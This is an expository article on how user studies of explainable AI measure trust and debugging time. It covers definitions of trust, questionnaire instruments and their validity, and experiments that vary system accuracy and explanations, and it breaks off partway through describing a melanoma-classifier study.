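# Perceived trustworthiness and debugging time as outcome measures in user studies of explainable AI

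## What user studies of explanations measure, and what trust means in them

Explainable AI (XAI) is machine learning research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use, build or audit them. The field mainly produces explanation methods, which are procedures that give an account of why a system produced an output. Researchers can evaluate these methods by computing a score without human participants, for instance by deleting the words that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. They can also run a user study, in which people work with the system and the researchers record how they fare. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveys 97 papers containing user studies and cites an estimate that only about 20 percent of XAI evaluations involve people.

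Papers that propose a new explanation method often report that participants in user studies trusted the system more, or found faults faster, when they saw the explanations. What either result shows about the method depends on what the researchers recorded and what they meant by trust.

### Kinds of explanation method

A heat map colours the parts of an input that mattered most to the output. If a system labels a chest X-ray as pneumonia, the heat map might show the lower left lung in red and the rest in blue. Weighted features do the same for tabular data. If a bank's system refuses a loan, the explanation might list missed payments at −0.6, income at −0.4 and length of employment at +0.1. LIME and SHAP are two popular procedures for producing such lists. LIME fits a simple linear model to the system's behaviour near one input, while SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the output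 among the features.

Other methods show similar cases. A bird classifier that labels a photograph "wren" can display the three training photographs it rates as most similar. Rules state a condition and a result, such as "if the applicant has missed two payments and owes more than half a year's income, refuse." Written reasons are ordinary sentences, such as a contract-checking program's message "This clause was flagged because the notice period is under thirty days."

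Weighted features and heat maps are both feature-based explanations, which Rong and colleagues found to be the most common type in user studies. They also list counterfactual explanations, which give a change that would have reversed the output, such as 4,000 more in income for a rejected loan applicant, and concept-based explanations, which refer to concepts such as "stripes" rather than to pixels. Most feature-based explanations in the surveyed papers are local, meaning they explain a single output. A global explanation, such as the full set of weights in a linear model, covers the system's behaviour on every input.

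### A typical study and its outcome measures

Suppose a team has devised a new way of listing weighted features. It recruits 200 people online and gives each of them forty loan applications with the system's prediction beside each one. Half the participants also see the weighted features. An outcome measure is whatever the team records to compare the two groups, such as a rating on a questionnaire, the share of predictions that people accept, the share of decisions they get right, or the minutes they take. A debugging study has the same structure but a different task. Participants receive a program or a trained model with a fault that the experimenters planted so that they know the right diagnosis. The experimenters then time how long participants take to report that they have found or repaired the fault.

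Slightly more than 55 percent of the surveyed studies put each participant in a single condition, as in the loan example. Around 30 percent put every participant through all conditions, and the rest mixed the two designs. Putting everyone through all conditions requires fewer people, which suits research on experts. One team in the survey worked with five radiologists. Studies of lay people are much larger, with up to 1,250 participants across five conditions.

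Much of what researchers know about trust in automated systems comes from studies of students and crowd workers, which affects how far the results generalize. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 papers that tried to bring users' trust into line with what a system could do. The online studies averaged 232 participants, and nearly all recruited them through crowdsourcing platforms. The laboratory studies averaged 72 participants; 29 of these studies reported recruiting students and only eight reported recruiting experts. The reviewers found no field studies.

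The choice of conditions can also limit what a study can find. Rong and colleagues point out that if a team only compares explanation techniques with one another, one will always come out ahead, but the team won't know whether it is better than no explanation.

They sort the outcome measures of the 97 papers into four groups.

| Group | What it covers | How studies record it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Confidence in the system and willingness to let it decide | Questionnaires; rate of agreement with the system's outputs |
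| Understanding | The user's grasp of how the system works | Self-ratings; tests in which users predict the system's output |
| Usability | Workload, helpfulness, satisfaction, ease of use, detection of undesired behaviour | Rating scales; number of bugs found; share of users who notice a bias |
| Human-AI performance | How well person and system do together | Share of correct decisions; time to complete the task |

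Debugging time has no group of its own and falls between the last two, usability and human-AI performance. Finding faults in a model comes under usability, as detection of undesired behaviour, and researchers tend to measure it by counting the bugs that participants identify. Time comes under human-AI performance, which Paleja and colleagues, one of the surveyed teams, defined as the time people took to finish the task. Unlike a count of real bugs found, completion time doesn't show whether participants were correct.

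### The system, the output and the explanation

Reliability is how often a thing does what people rely on it to do. In a study of explanations, the reliability of at least three things could be in question: the system as a whole, the single output on the screen, and the explanation that comes with it. One of these can be reliable when another is not.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that makes yes-or-no decisions and is right half the time, no better than a coin, but whose errors follow a pattern that an explanation reveals. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model scores 1,000 loan applicants and is right about 90 percent of the time for the 500 who own a home and about 10 percent of the time for the 500 who rent. Once the explanation reveals this pattern, a loan officer who can see that an applicant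 owns a home has good grounds for accepting the model's output, even though the model as a whole is still right only half the time. The paper concludes that trust in a model's correctness is a matter of whether the user has access to the patterns that distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

An explanation can fail even when the output is right. Suppose the X-ray system correctly reports pneumonia because it detected a small metal marker that one hospital, which has many pneumonia patients, places in the corner of its images. If the heat map highlights the lung, the explanation is unfaithful, since it does not show what drove the output. A doctor looking at that heat map has every reason to think the system bases its reports on the lungs, and she will still believe this at the next hospital, which does not use the marker. Now suppose the system wrongly reports pneumonia in a healthy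 patient and the heat map highlights the marker. The output is wrong but the explanation is faithful, and it gives the doctor what she needs to reject the output. If she does, her trust in that output falls, and the explanation method has worked.

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with fidelity, which is how often a simple model used as an explanation gives the same output as the system it explains. A short list of rules might have high fidelity, matching the loan system in 97 of 100 cases, but be unfaithful because it uses the applicant's postcode while the system uses income. The outputs usually match because postcode and income are correlated in the data.

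### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust means different things in different studies. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two experiments. Lai and Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones, and measured trust as the percentage of cases in which people relied on the machine's prediction. Heat maps and similar examples raised that percentage. Cheng and colleagues asked people to work out how an algorithm decided on university admissions, and measured trust with a survey scale. The explanations did not change the survey scores. The two results may be compatible, because Lai and Tan measured behavior while Cheng and colleagues measured self-reported trust.

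Much of the literature takes its definition of trust from organizational research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions because it expects the other to do something that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. They distinguish the willingness to take a risk, which is trust, from actually taking it. They also distinguish trust from predictability, since a boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees don't trust him with it.

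Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, applied the idea to machines but defined trust as the user's attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention may or may not lead to behaviour. Perceived trustworthiness, a person's belief about how trustworthy a system is, comes at the start of this sequence. Reliance, which means acting on the system's output, comes at the end. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) gives the example of a physician who accepts a medical system's predictions. Many other factors affect whether perceived trustworthiness leads to reliance. For example, an operator who trusts an automatic controller may lack the time to switch it on, or may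 find that doing so takes more effort than it saves.

Lee and See also write that trust in automation can rest on the machine's performance, the process by which it works, or the purpose for which it was built. An explanation gives users information about process, and they then infer performance from it. For example, if an explanation shows that a model looks at the lung, users infer that the model will be right about lungs. This inference is worthless when the explanation is unfaithful, but it seems just as natural to users.

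Jacovi and colleagues define trust relative to a contract, a stated or implicit expectation of what the system will do, such as "predicts correctly" or "does not discriminate by race". A system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of fulfilling it, regardless of what anyone believes. A person trusts the system to that contract if she perceives it as trustworthy to the contract and accepts vulnerability to its actions. She distrusts it if she refuses that vulnerability because she believes it may fail, so having no opinion does not count as distrust. Trust and trustworthiness also depend on context. For example, a medical classifier may fulfil its contract for patients who resemble those in its training data but not for patients with rare features.

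On this definition, trust requires vulnerability, so it does not arise if nothing bad can happen to a participant when the system errs. The paper therefore holds that experiments which simply ask people whether they trust a model on some trivial task measure neither trust nor trustworthiness. It examined ERASER, a collection of language datasets for testing explanations, and by its own rough thresholds found only two or three tasks laborious and risky enough for trust to be a meaningful question. This standard is strict and can be disputed, since a crowd worker with no stake can still form a sensible opinion of a system. But that opinion is perceived trustworthiness, and reported trust, the answer a participant gives on a questionnaire, is often only a report of it.

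Trust and distrust can also each be warranted or unwarranted, and Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, sets out the four combinations.

| | System trustworthy | System not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **User trusts it** | Warranted trust | Unwarranted trust |
| **User distrusts it** | Unwarranted distrust | Warranted distrust |

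As Miller indicates, the table slightly oversimplifies the definition behind it. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their test is counterfactual. If making the system worse at keeping its contract would not change the user's trust, that trust is unwarranted, even if the system is excellent.

The ideal is calibrated trust, which is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. Wischnewski and colleagues describe it as a match between perceived and actual trustworthiness. Trust that exceeds a system's abilities leads to over-reliance, in which users accept wrong outputs. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let a malfunctioning navigation system take it off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Trust that falls short leads to under-reliance, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers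 that could have helped them. Trust can also match reliability on average and still be poorly calibrated. A user may trust a system that is right 60 percent of the time almost as much as one that is right 95 percent of the time, which Lee and See call poor resolution. She may also trust all of a system's functions equally when only some of them work well, which they call low functional specificity.

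### Hard cases for the definitions

Suppose a hospital requires a nurse to follow the ranking of a triage program that she believes underrates elderly patients. She follows it every time but does not trust it. Mayer and colleagues observed that controls and a lack of alternatives can make people cooperate without trusting. Her case is a little hard to classify under the contractual definition, because she is vulnerable to the program's errors without having accepted that vulnerability. The natural reading is that exposure under orders is not acceptance, and that she distrusts the program. Any study that treats agreement with the system as "observed trust" will still score her as highly trusting. The same can happen with a laboratory participant who follows the advice only because they have no idea how to do the task alone.

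Now suppose a loan officer trusts a scoring system because its screens look polished, and the system is in fact very accurate. Jacovi and colleagues use nearly the same example and point out that a well-funded project tends to produce both a good interface and a good model, so a good interface is evidence of a good model. The officer correctly perceives the system as highly trustworthy, and relying on it serves her well. Her trust is still unwarranted, because it would persist however bad the model became, as long as the screens stayed the same. Researchers could not detect this from her questionnaire or her decisions while the system stays accurate. They would have to change its reliability and see whether she notices.

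The definitions disagree about a user who trusts a tool but checks everything it tells him. Suppose a programmer's debugging tool names the line most likely to contain a fault. He sincerely says he trusts the tool, but he inspects every line it names before changing the code. Under Lee and See's definition he trusts it, because he has the attitude they call trust. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. Their definition allows him to trust a tool he can monitor, but if his checks would catch any error with little effort, he has almost nothing to lose and merely has a high opinion of the tool. His checks may be incomplete, however. He inspects only the lines the tool names, so he still depends on it not to pass over faulty ones.

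Checking takes time, so if a new explanation leads him to stop checking, his debugging time will fall and his reported trust may rise, even if the tool has given him no better reason for confidence.

### From the two results to a verdict on the method

When participants who saw the explanations trusted the system more and finished debugging sooner, the inference that the explanation method is good needs examining.

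There is some reason to treat higher trust and shorter debugging time as evidence that explanations carry real information about a system. If they do, people should come to trust a good system for good reasons and need less time to find a fault. A rise in trust can also be informative because it is not guaranteed. Rong and colleagues found that only about half of the surveyed papers comparing explanations with no explanations or with placebo explanations (random ones that carry no information about the output) could confirm a gain in trust.

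Miller objects that researchers usually count higher trust as a success without knowing whether participants ought to trust the model, when trust should fall if the model is poor. Wischnewski and colleagues excluded from their review any study that merely compared trust with and without an explanation, because nobody can judge whether an increase in trust is appropriate without knowing what the system can do. Jacovi and colleagues restate the aim of XAI to include raising distrust in systems that do not deserve trust. On that view, the same explanation method might succeed by raising trust ratings for one system and lowering them for another.

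The word "sooner" needs similar care, because a participant can finish quickly with the wrong diagnosis. "Good" may mean that the explanations are faithful to the system or that they help people act well. An explanation can help without being faithful, as in the example of the X-ray with its metal marker, where a doctor can make the right decision using a heat map that misrepresents how the system reached its output.

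## How questionnaires measure trust

Most researchers who measure trust in AI use a questionnaire. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89 percent of publications on trust in AI measure it this way. Participants rate how much they agree with statements about a system, and the researchers combine the ratings into a score. Questionnaires suit Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, since attitudes can't be observed directly. But a higher score only means higher trust if the statements measure trust, and researchers often haven't checked that they do.

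### The main instruments

The trust scale that appears most often in research on human-AI interaction predates nearly all of it. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) developed the scale for the US Air Force in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, and a journal version followed in 2000. They wanted to derive the scale from data instead of theory. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped them compile a list of 96 words related to trust. Another 120 students rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust. Then 30 people compared 30 of the words in pairs, 435 in all, and rated how similar they were. The team grouped the similar words and derived 12 statements from the groups, without having participants rate an actual machine at any stage.

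Five of the twelve statements are negative. The user rates how far the system is deceptive, behaves in an underhanded way, arouses suspicion, makes them wary or could cause harm. The other seven cover confidence, security, integrity, dependability, reliability, trust and familiarity with the system. Answers run from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Some researchers reverse the negative answers, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all twelve. Others report separate scores for trust and distrust. The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, notes that the developers did not report how they turned words into statements, and that it is unclear whether they tested the statements.

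Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire (TiA), published in 2019, comes from transport research, which studies automation such as self-driving cars. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists its 19 statements, which fall into six subscales.

| Subscale | Statements | What participants rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability/competence | 6 | Whether the system works reliably and interprets situations correctly |
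| Understanding/predictability | 4 | Whether its state was clear and its reactions foreseeable |
| Familiarity | 2 | Whether they already know or have used similar systems |
| Intention of developers | 2 | Whether the developers are trustworthy and care about users' well-being |
| Propensity to trust | 3 | Whether they tend to trust automated systems in general |
| Trust in automation | 2 | Whether they trust this system and can rely on it |

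Participants answer on a five-point scale, and researchers reverse the scores for the five negatively worded statements. They can then average each subscale or add up all 19 answers, which gives a total between 19 and 95. Only the last two statements are directly about trust in the system. Most of the others concern perceived trustworthiness, and five concern the user's experience or general disposition. Having used many similar systems therefore raises a person's total and makes them appear more trusting.

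Hoffman and colleagues proposed a trust scale for explainable AI in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), drawing largely on earlier scales, including Jian's. Its eight statements, again with five-point answers, cover confidence in the tool, its predictability, reliability and speed, safety in relying on it, wariness of it, whether it outperforms a novice, and whether the user likes using it for decisions. Researchers reverse the scoring of the wariness item and average the answers. The scale is meant for studies of explanations, but none of its statements mentions explanations. Hoffman and colleagues recommended the scale without testing it. Scharowski and colleagues later included it in the same experiment as Jian's scale, and an early version of their paper reported that the results supported its quality.

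Many studies ask only how far participants agree with "I trust this system". This is quick enough to repeat after every output, unlike a 19-item questionnaire. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared a single question with two validated questionnaires in a COVID-19 triage scenario and found them equally sensitive to changes in trust. This supports using the single question when a researcher only wants to know whether something changed. It doesn't show what changed, because answers to a question that mostly measured annoyance would also change when the system made errors.

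### Internal consistency and construct validity

To support a trust scale, papers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which measures internal consistency, or how closely the answers to different items go together. For a scale of k items, the formula is:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If the answers are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is 0. If people who rate one item high also rate the others high, the total varies much more and alpha approaches 1. Researchers commonly treat 0.7 as acceptable.

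A high alpha does not show what the items measure. Suppose five people each try a different version of a loan program, rate three statements from 1 to 7, and also rate how much they like the look of the program's screens.

| Person | Confident in it | Dependable | Trust it | Total | Like the screens | Predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 7 | 6 | 19 | 6 | 70% |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 | 7 | 90% |
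| Chloe | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 80% |
| Dev | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 90% |
| Eva | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 70% |

The item variances are 2.5, 4.5 and 4.5, which add up to 11.5, and the variance of the total is 32.5. Alpha is therefore 1.5 × (1 − 11.5/32.5), or about 0.97, which is excellent. But the total correlates at 0.95 with liking the screens and at exactly 0 with how often the program was right. A team that reported only alpha would miss both correlations. Alpha would be the same if the sixth column held years of experience with similar software, but the items would then be measuring familiarity.

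People who are more familiar with AI also tend to report more trust in it. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), scores on a trust scale correlated at 0.44 with how often people used generative AI. This doesn't prove that the scale is faulty, since people may use what they trust, but researchers comparing two groups should check that the groups have similar experience. Researchers can also measure feelings separately. The questionnaire in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) has separate items for cognitive trust (alpha = 0.89) and affective trust (alpha = 0.78).

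Alpha also rises with the number of items. If all items have equal variances and every pair correlates at 0.3, three items give an alpha of 0.56 and twelve give 0.84, although the items are no more closely related.

Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures the concept it is named after. To test it, researchers use factor analysis to check whether the pattern of answers fits the number of separate concepts the scale is supposed to contain. They also check that the score correlates strongly with measures of related concepts and less strongly with measures of different ones, such as mood. And they can change the system's trustworthiness and see whether the score changes accordingly. The three items in the invented example would have failed this last test.

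### Trust and distrust as one dimension

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites because, for automated systems, words' ratings for trust correlated at −0.95 with their ratings for distrust. This correlation is across words. Participants rated "honesty" as close to trust and far from distrust, and "deception" the other way round. This shows that people use "trust" and "distrust" as opposites, but not that a person who becomes more confident in a machine becomes less wary of it to the same degree.

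Scharowski and colleagues tested the question on people's reactions to AI systems, in a study presented in its final form at a conference in June 2025. Each of 1,485 US residents watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One system performed well and the other badly. When the car performed badly, it approached a crosswalk, seemingly without slowing for a pedestrian. When the chatbot did, it claimed that 50 is bigger than 5000. After each video, participants filled in Jian's scale, with "AI" in place of "system".

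A model with a single factor running from distrust to trust fitted the answers badly. Its comparative fit index was 0.887, when it should be at least 0.95. Separate factors for trust and distrust raised the index to 0.952. They also improved another measure, on which lower is better, from 0.157 to 0.103, but this still missed the target of below 0.06. The alphas were 0.94 for the trust items and 0.88 for the distrust items. The two scores correlated strongly, at −0.70, but much less than the −0.95 for words. Trust correlated with positive feelings at 0.41, while distrust correlated with them at only −0.17.

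The two factors may also partly reflect the wording of the items. All five distrust items are negatively worded, and people sometimes answer such items differently whatever they are about, for instance because they don't notice the change of direction. Wording would not easily account for the uneven correlations with mood, though. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, make a theoretical case for separating trust and distrust. On the view they describe, someone can be high in both by pursuing the opportunities in a relationship while monitoring its risks, like a programmer who trusts his debugging tool but inspects every line it names. They acknowledge that empirical tests of this view are scarce.

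The choice of scoring matters because a good explanation might raise both trust and distrust. Suppose that without explanations users average 4 on the seven trust items and 3 on the five distrust items. After seeing explanations, they have more confidence in the system's strengths but also know where it fails, and the averages rise to 5 and 4.4. The combined score, which reverses the distrust items, is 4.42 in both cases, so a team using it would report that the explanations had no effect on trust. Scharowski and colleagues conclude that researchers should keep the two scores separate.

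Their experiment also gives some reassurance about the scale, because trust scores were higher for the systems that performed well. Whether the system was trustworthy accounted for about 45 percent of the variance in scores, a very large effect. But the failures were blatant, participants only watched videos of the systems, and the videos did not compare explanations. The result does not show whether the scale would detect the difference between a system that is right 80 percent of the time and one that is right 90 percent, or between a faithful explanation and an unfaithful one.

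### Wording, order and untested items

Jian's scale may also bias answers upward. In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found evidence that the original version skews towards positive ratings. Order is one plausible cause, since participants rate all five negative statements before the seven positive ones. After denying that a film recommender is deceptive or harmful, they may be more inclined to agree that it is dependable. A constant upward bias would affect any claim that trust was "high" because the average was above the midpoint, but not the difference between two groups who answer the same scale. If most answers are already near the top, though, an explanation has little room to raise them.

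Other faults come from changing a scale or writing a new one. According to an estimate that Scharowski and colleagues cite, more than half of publications alter the validated questionnaires they use, often by replacing "the system" with another term. Few researchers then retest the altered version, even though people's judgements of a technology can depend on what researchers call it. Writing new items is riskier, because nobody knows whether they belong together. *What Needs Attention?* (2025) tested an unvalidated questionnaire that sorted items about software developers' trust in generative AI into five groups. The data supported four groups, with some items grouped differently.

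Retesting a scale need not take much work. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) used an eleven-item trust scale with the names of its own AI systems inserted. Before using the scores, the researchers compared a two-factor and a three-factor model of the scale on their own participants' answers and rejected the three-factor model. They still had to adjust the two-factor model because answers to two of the items were closely related, which the alphas of 0.94 and 0.95 would not have shown.

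### The system or the explanation

A statement such as "I trust this system" does not specify whether participants should rate the model, its explanations or the whole product. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 comparative studies from 2015 to 2019, mostly on recommendations or social feeds. Fifteen measured trust in the model. Seventeen included explanations, but only three of those measured trust in the explanation.

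Trust in a model and trust in its explanation can move in opposite directions. If a heat map shows a doctor that an X-ray system relies on a metal marker in the image, she may trust the explanation more and the model less. If the questionnaire only mentions "the system", she could report either more trust or less. Separate questions about the model and the explanation would record both changes, but they could not establish that the explanation was faithful to the model. Only two of the reviewed studies varied how closely the explanation matched the model. In one of them, trust differed little between real and placebo explanations, which Sperrle and colleagues found worrying.

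### Two recent studies

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding good settings for a machine or program when nobody knows the formula that links settings to results. It tries some settings and uses the results to choose what to try next. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) gave 213 online participants a simulated egg cooker with settings proposed by such an optimiser. The proposed settings were slightly off, and participants had five attempts per egg to correct them. The explanations, presented as a bar chart, a rule or a sentence, indicated which settings to leave alone and what range to try for the others. Each participant cooked three eggs without explanations and completed the TiA, then cooked three more with one of the explanation formats and completed the TiA again.

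The share of perfect eggs rose from 29 percent in the part of the study without explanations to 54 percent in the part with them. Reported trust, measured by the average TiA total, rose from 58.6 to 61.2, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The increase in trust was statistically significant for every explanation format, and the formats did not differ significantly from one another.

It is hard to tell how much of the rise in trust the explanations caused, because the block without them always came first. By the second block, participants had more practice and knew the interface, and this seems to have affected their scores. Familiarity, which covers past experience of similar systems, rose from 2.1 to 2.4 on the five-point scale, although an explanation can't give anyone such experience. Understanding/predictability, where one would most expect an explanation to help, stayed at 3.3.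 Scores did rise clearly on two questions about understanding that the team wrote itself, so the conclusion depends partly on which items a reader gives more weight. Starting half the participants with explanations would have separated the effect of explanations from that of order.

Participants also learned after each attempt how well the egg had turned out. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that good results may have raised people's confidence and sense of understanding even if they did not understand the system. The term "the system" is also ambiguous. Ratings of reliability and competence rose even though the optimiser's proposals needed correction in both blocks, which makes sense if participants were rating the optimiser together with its explanations, but not if they were rating the proposals alone. All the explanations were truthful, so the study did not test whether misleading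 ones would also have raised the scores.

The totals rose by 3.5 points for rules, 2.6 for charts and 1.6 for sentences. The study did not detect a significant difference between the formats, but this does not show that they are equally good.

*Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) studied DashAI, a program for building machine learning models without writing code. Ten novices and ten experts used its three explanation methods, either one after another or together. At least 80 percent of participants succeeded at each explanation task, which is reasonable evidence that people can use the explanation module. Novices tended to rate the explanations more favourably than experts on a separate satisfaction questionnaire, but the difference was not statistically significant in this small sample (p = 0.082).

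The team measured trust with ten items adapted from the TiA and reported an alpha of 0.60. They advised caution but still concluded that explanations had improved perceived predictability and confidence. The design can't support this conclusion, because every participant saw explanations and nobody completed the scale beforehand. Three of the ten items also mention explanations. Participants rated, for example, whether explanations made it easier to decide when to trust the system. Agreeing with that statement expresses a favourable opinion of the explanations, but participants could agree even if the explanations had no effect on anyone's decisions.

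The low alpha is unsurprising because the items cover different things, including familiarity with similar systems, a general tendency to trust automation and willingness to recommend the program. If alpha was calculated from all ten items, the average correlation between them is only about 0.13. A total score on such a scale has no clear meaning, since two participants with different attitudes to DashAI could get the same score. The estimate of alpha is also imprecise because the study had only 20 participants.

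## Whether reported trust follows reliability

A good questionnaire accurately records how much users trust a system, whether or not the system is reliable. To learn whether trust ratings follow reliability, researchers have to make one system more reliable than another and compare the ratings. They can also change only the explanation and see whether the ratings change even though the system is equally reliable.

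### The average correlation

Many studies test the simpler question of whether people trust AI systems more when the systems are more explainable. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024, mostly excluding generative AI and explanations written by language models. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (95 percent confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Trust tends to be higher where explainability is higher, but the link is weak, and explainability accounts for only about 4 percent of the variance in trust (0.196² ≈ 0.038).

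The confidence interval is narrow because it describes only the average correlation. Atf and Lewis estimate that 78 percent of the variation between the results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. They estimate the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the true correlations are roughly normally distributed, they range from about 0 to nearly 0.4 across studies.

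The pooled studies varied widely in topic and method. Seventeen dealt with data governance and ethics, 22 with transparency and bias, 18 with user interface design, and 33 with other topics. Sixty measured trust with surveys, while the other 30 used qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. An average across such different studies is a poor guide to the effect of any particular explanation method.

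Even a large correlation would not show that the trust was deserved. Suppose one system is right 95 percent of the time and another 55 percent. Without explanations, users of both report an average trust of 4.0 on a seven-point scale. Two explanation methods then have these effects:

| | Trust in the 95% system | Trust in the 55% system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
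| Method A | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Method B | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

An explanation method that raises trust by half a point whether the system is good or bad produces a positive correlation between explanations and trust. A method that helps users tell good systems from bad ones can produce a correlation of zero. Atf and Lewis correlated explainability with trust but did not include how often the systems were right, so their analysis can't distinguish between these two kinds of method. Studies that compare ratings with and without explanations on a single system have the same problem.

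### Changing the accuracy of the system

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied both accuracy and explanations. Participants played a social media administrator who has to find offensive tweets. Each labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then relabelled them with a classifier's predictions alongside. The three classifiers were right 97, 76 and 3 percent of the time, the last because the team trained it on reversed labels.

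Two-thirds of the conditions also included an explanation, which highlighted four words in each tweet. These were either the ones that mattered most to the classifier or ones picked at random. The team called this a difference in fidelity, but it is closer to faithfulness. As a check, the researchers removed all but the highlighted words and ran the classifiers again. The classifiers repeated their original predictions at least 97 percent of the time with the words that mattered most, and 72 to 77 percent of the time with the random words.

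Each participant saw only one combination of classifier and explanation and then completed the TiA. The average scores of the 286 valid participants, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| Classifier's accuracy | Real highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Classifier accuracy affected trust ratings most. Without highlights, trust was one point higher for the best classifier than for the worst, or about two standard deviations. Highlights never raised trust. Statistically chosen and random highlights both lowered it for the classifier with 97 percent accuracy, and random highlights also lowered it for the one with 76 percent. The team suggests that people expect human-like reasoning, and that statistically chosen words can look as odd to them as random ones.

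The real highlights may also have made it harder to tell a good classifier from a mediocre one. Trust was 0.4 higher for the 97 percent classifier than for the 76 percent one without highlights, but only 0.1 higher with real highlights. This comparison is tentative because each condition had only about 32 people, and the team tested differences between pairs of conditions, not whether the 0.4 and 0.1 gaps differed from each other.

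Another weakness of the ratings is that participants seem to have judged predictability from a general impression of how good the classifier was. The 3 percent classifier always gives the opposite label from the 97 percent classifier, so the two are equally predictable, and anyone who noticed could reverse the bad one's predictions and be right 97 percent of the time. Yet without highlights, participants rated the predictability of the bad classifier at 2.1 and the good one at 3.2.

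Participants' behavior also differed from their reported trust. With the 97 percent classifier, each participant had only about one chance to abandon a correct label for a wrong prediction. They did so 36 percent of the time with real highlights and 6 percent of the time with none, although trust ratings were higher without highlights. Papenmeier and colleagues caution that this behavioral measure varied widely.

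*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) used a task with a less obvious right answer than judging offensive tweets. Its 218 participants rated how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk, from 0 to 100 percent. They saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's estimate of suitability. The estimate was accurate for three applicants and 40 percent too low for the other three, judged against a standard that the researchers had derived from the ratings of six graduate students in organizational psychology. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had raised or lowered the estimate.

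Trust, measured with a single five-point question, averaged 2.97 after accurate estimates and 2.53 after inaccurate ones. The charts made almost no difference to trust, although the researchers had designed them to expose the errors. When an estimate was too low, the bars in its chart were also too negative. For example, one chart showed the final grade as a serious weakness when the CV listed an above-average grade. Participants with charts felt they understood the algorithm better (3.04 against 2.58), but they were no more surprised by the wrong estimates than participants without charts. In an exploratory analysis, participants with charts also kept their own ratings closer to the wrong estimates.

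After each applicant, participants also reported whether the estimate was what they had expected. These answers statistically accounted for the whole effect of accuracy on trust, which fell from 0.44 to −0.01 after adjustment for expectations. This would mean that people read the CV, form a rough opinion and lose trust when the estimate differs from it. The evidence for this is weak, partly because the team made expectations central only while writing the paper, which departs from the preregistration. Participants also rated their trust and reported their expectations at the same point, so a general feeling about the estimate could have shaped both answers.

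If the account is right, users' trust depends on whether the system agrees with them rather than on whether it is accurate. For example, a recruiter who underrates an applicant will find a correct estimate surprisingly high, and may trust the system less as a result. Hunsicker and colleagues acknowledge that a system may rightly contradict its user, but they studied only the case in which the system was wrong.

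Users of medical software often can't form a reliable opinion of their own. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, a preregistered online study of 418 people in the UK. Participants judged 15 predictions from a system that distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles. Each screen showed the image, a melanoma score, a heat map and a score for how closely the image resembled the training data. Participants learned the warning signs of melanoma beforehand but never found out which predictions were correct.

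The researchers divided the cases into five packages that differed in how well the system performed on them, and gave each participant one package. They also varied the introduction across five groups. One group saw no example predictions, another saw confident ones, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating or blurring an image could greatly change the prediction.

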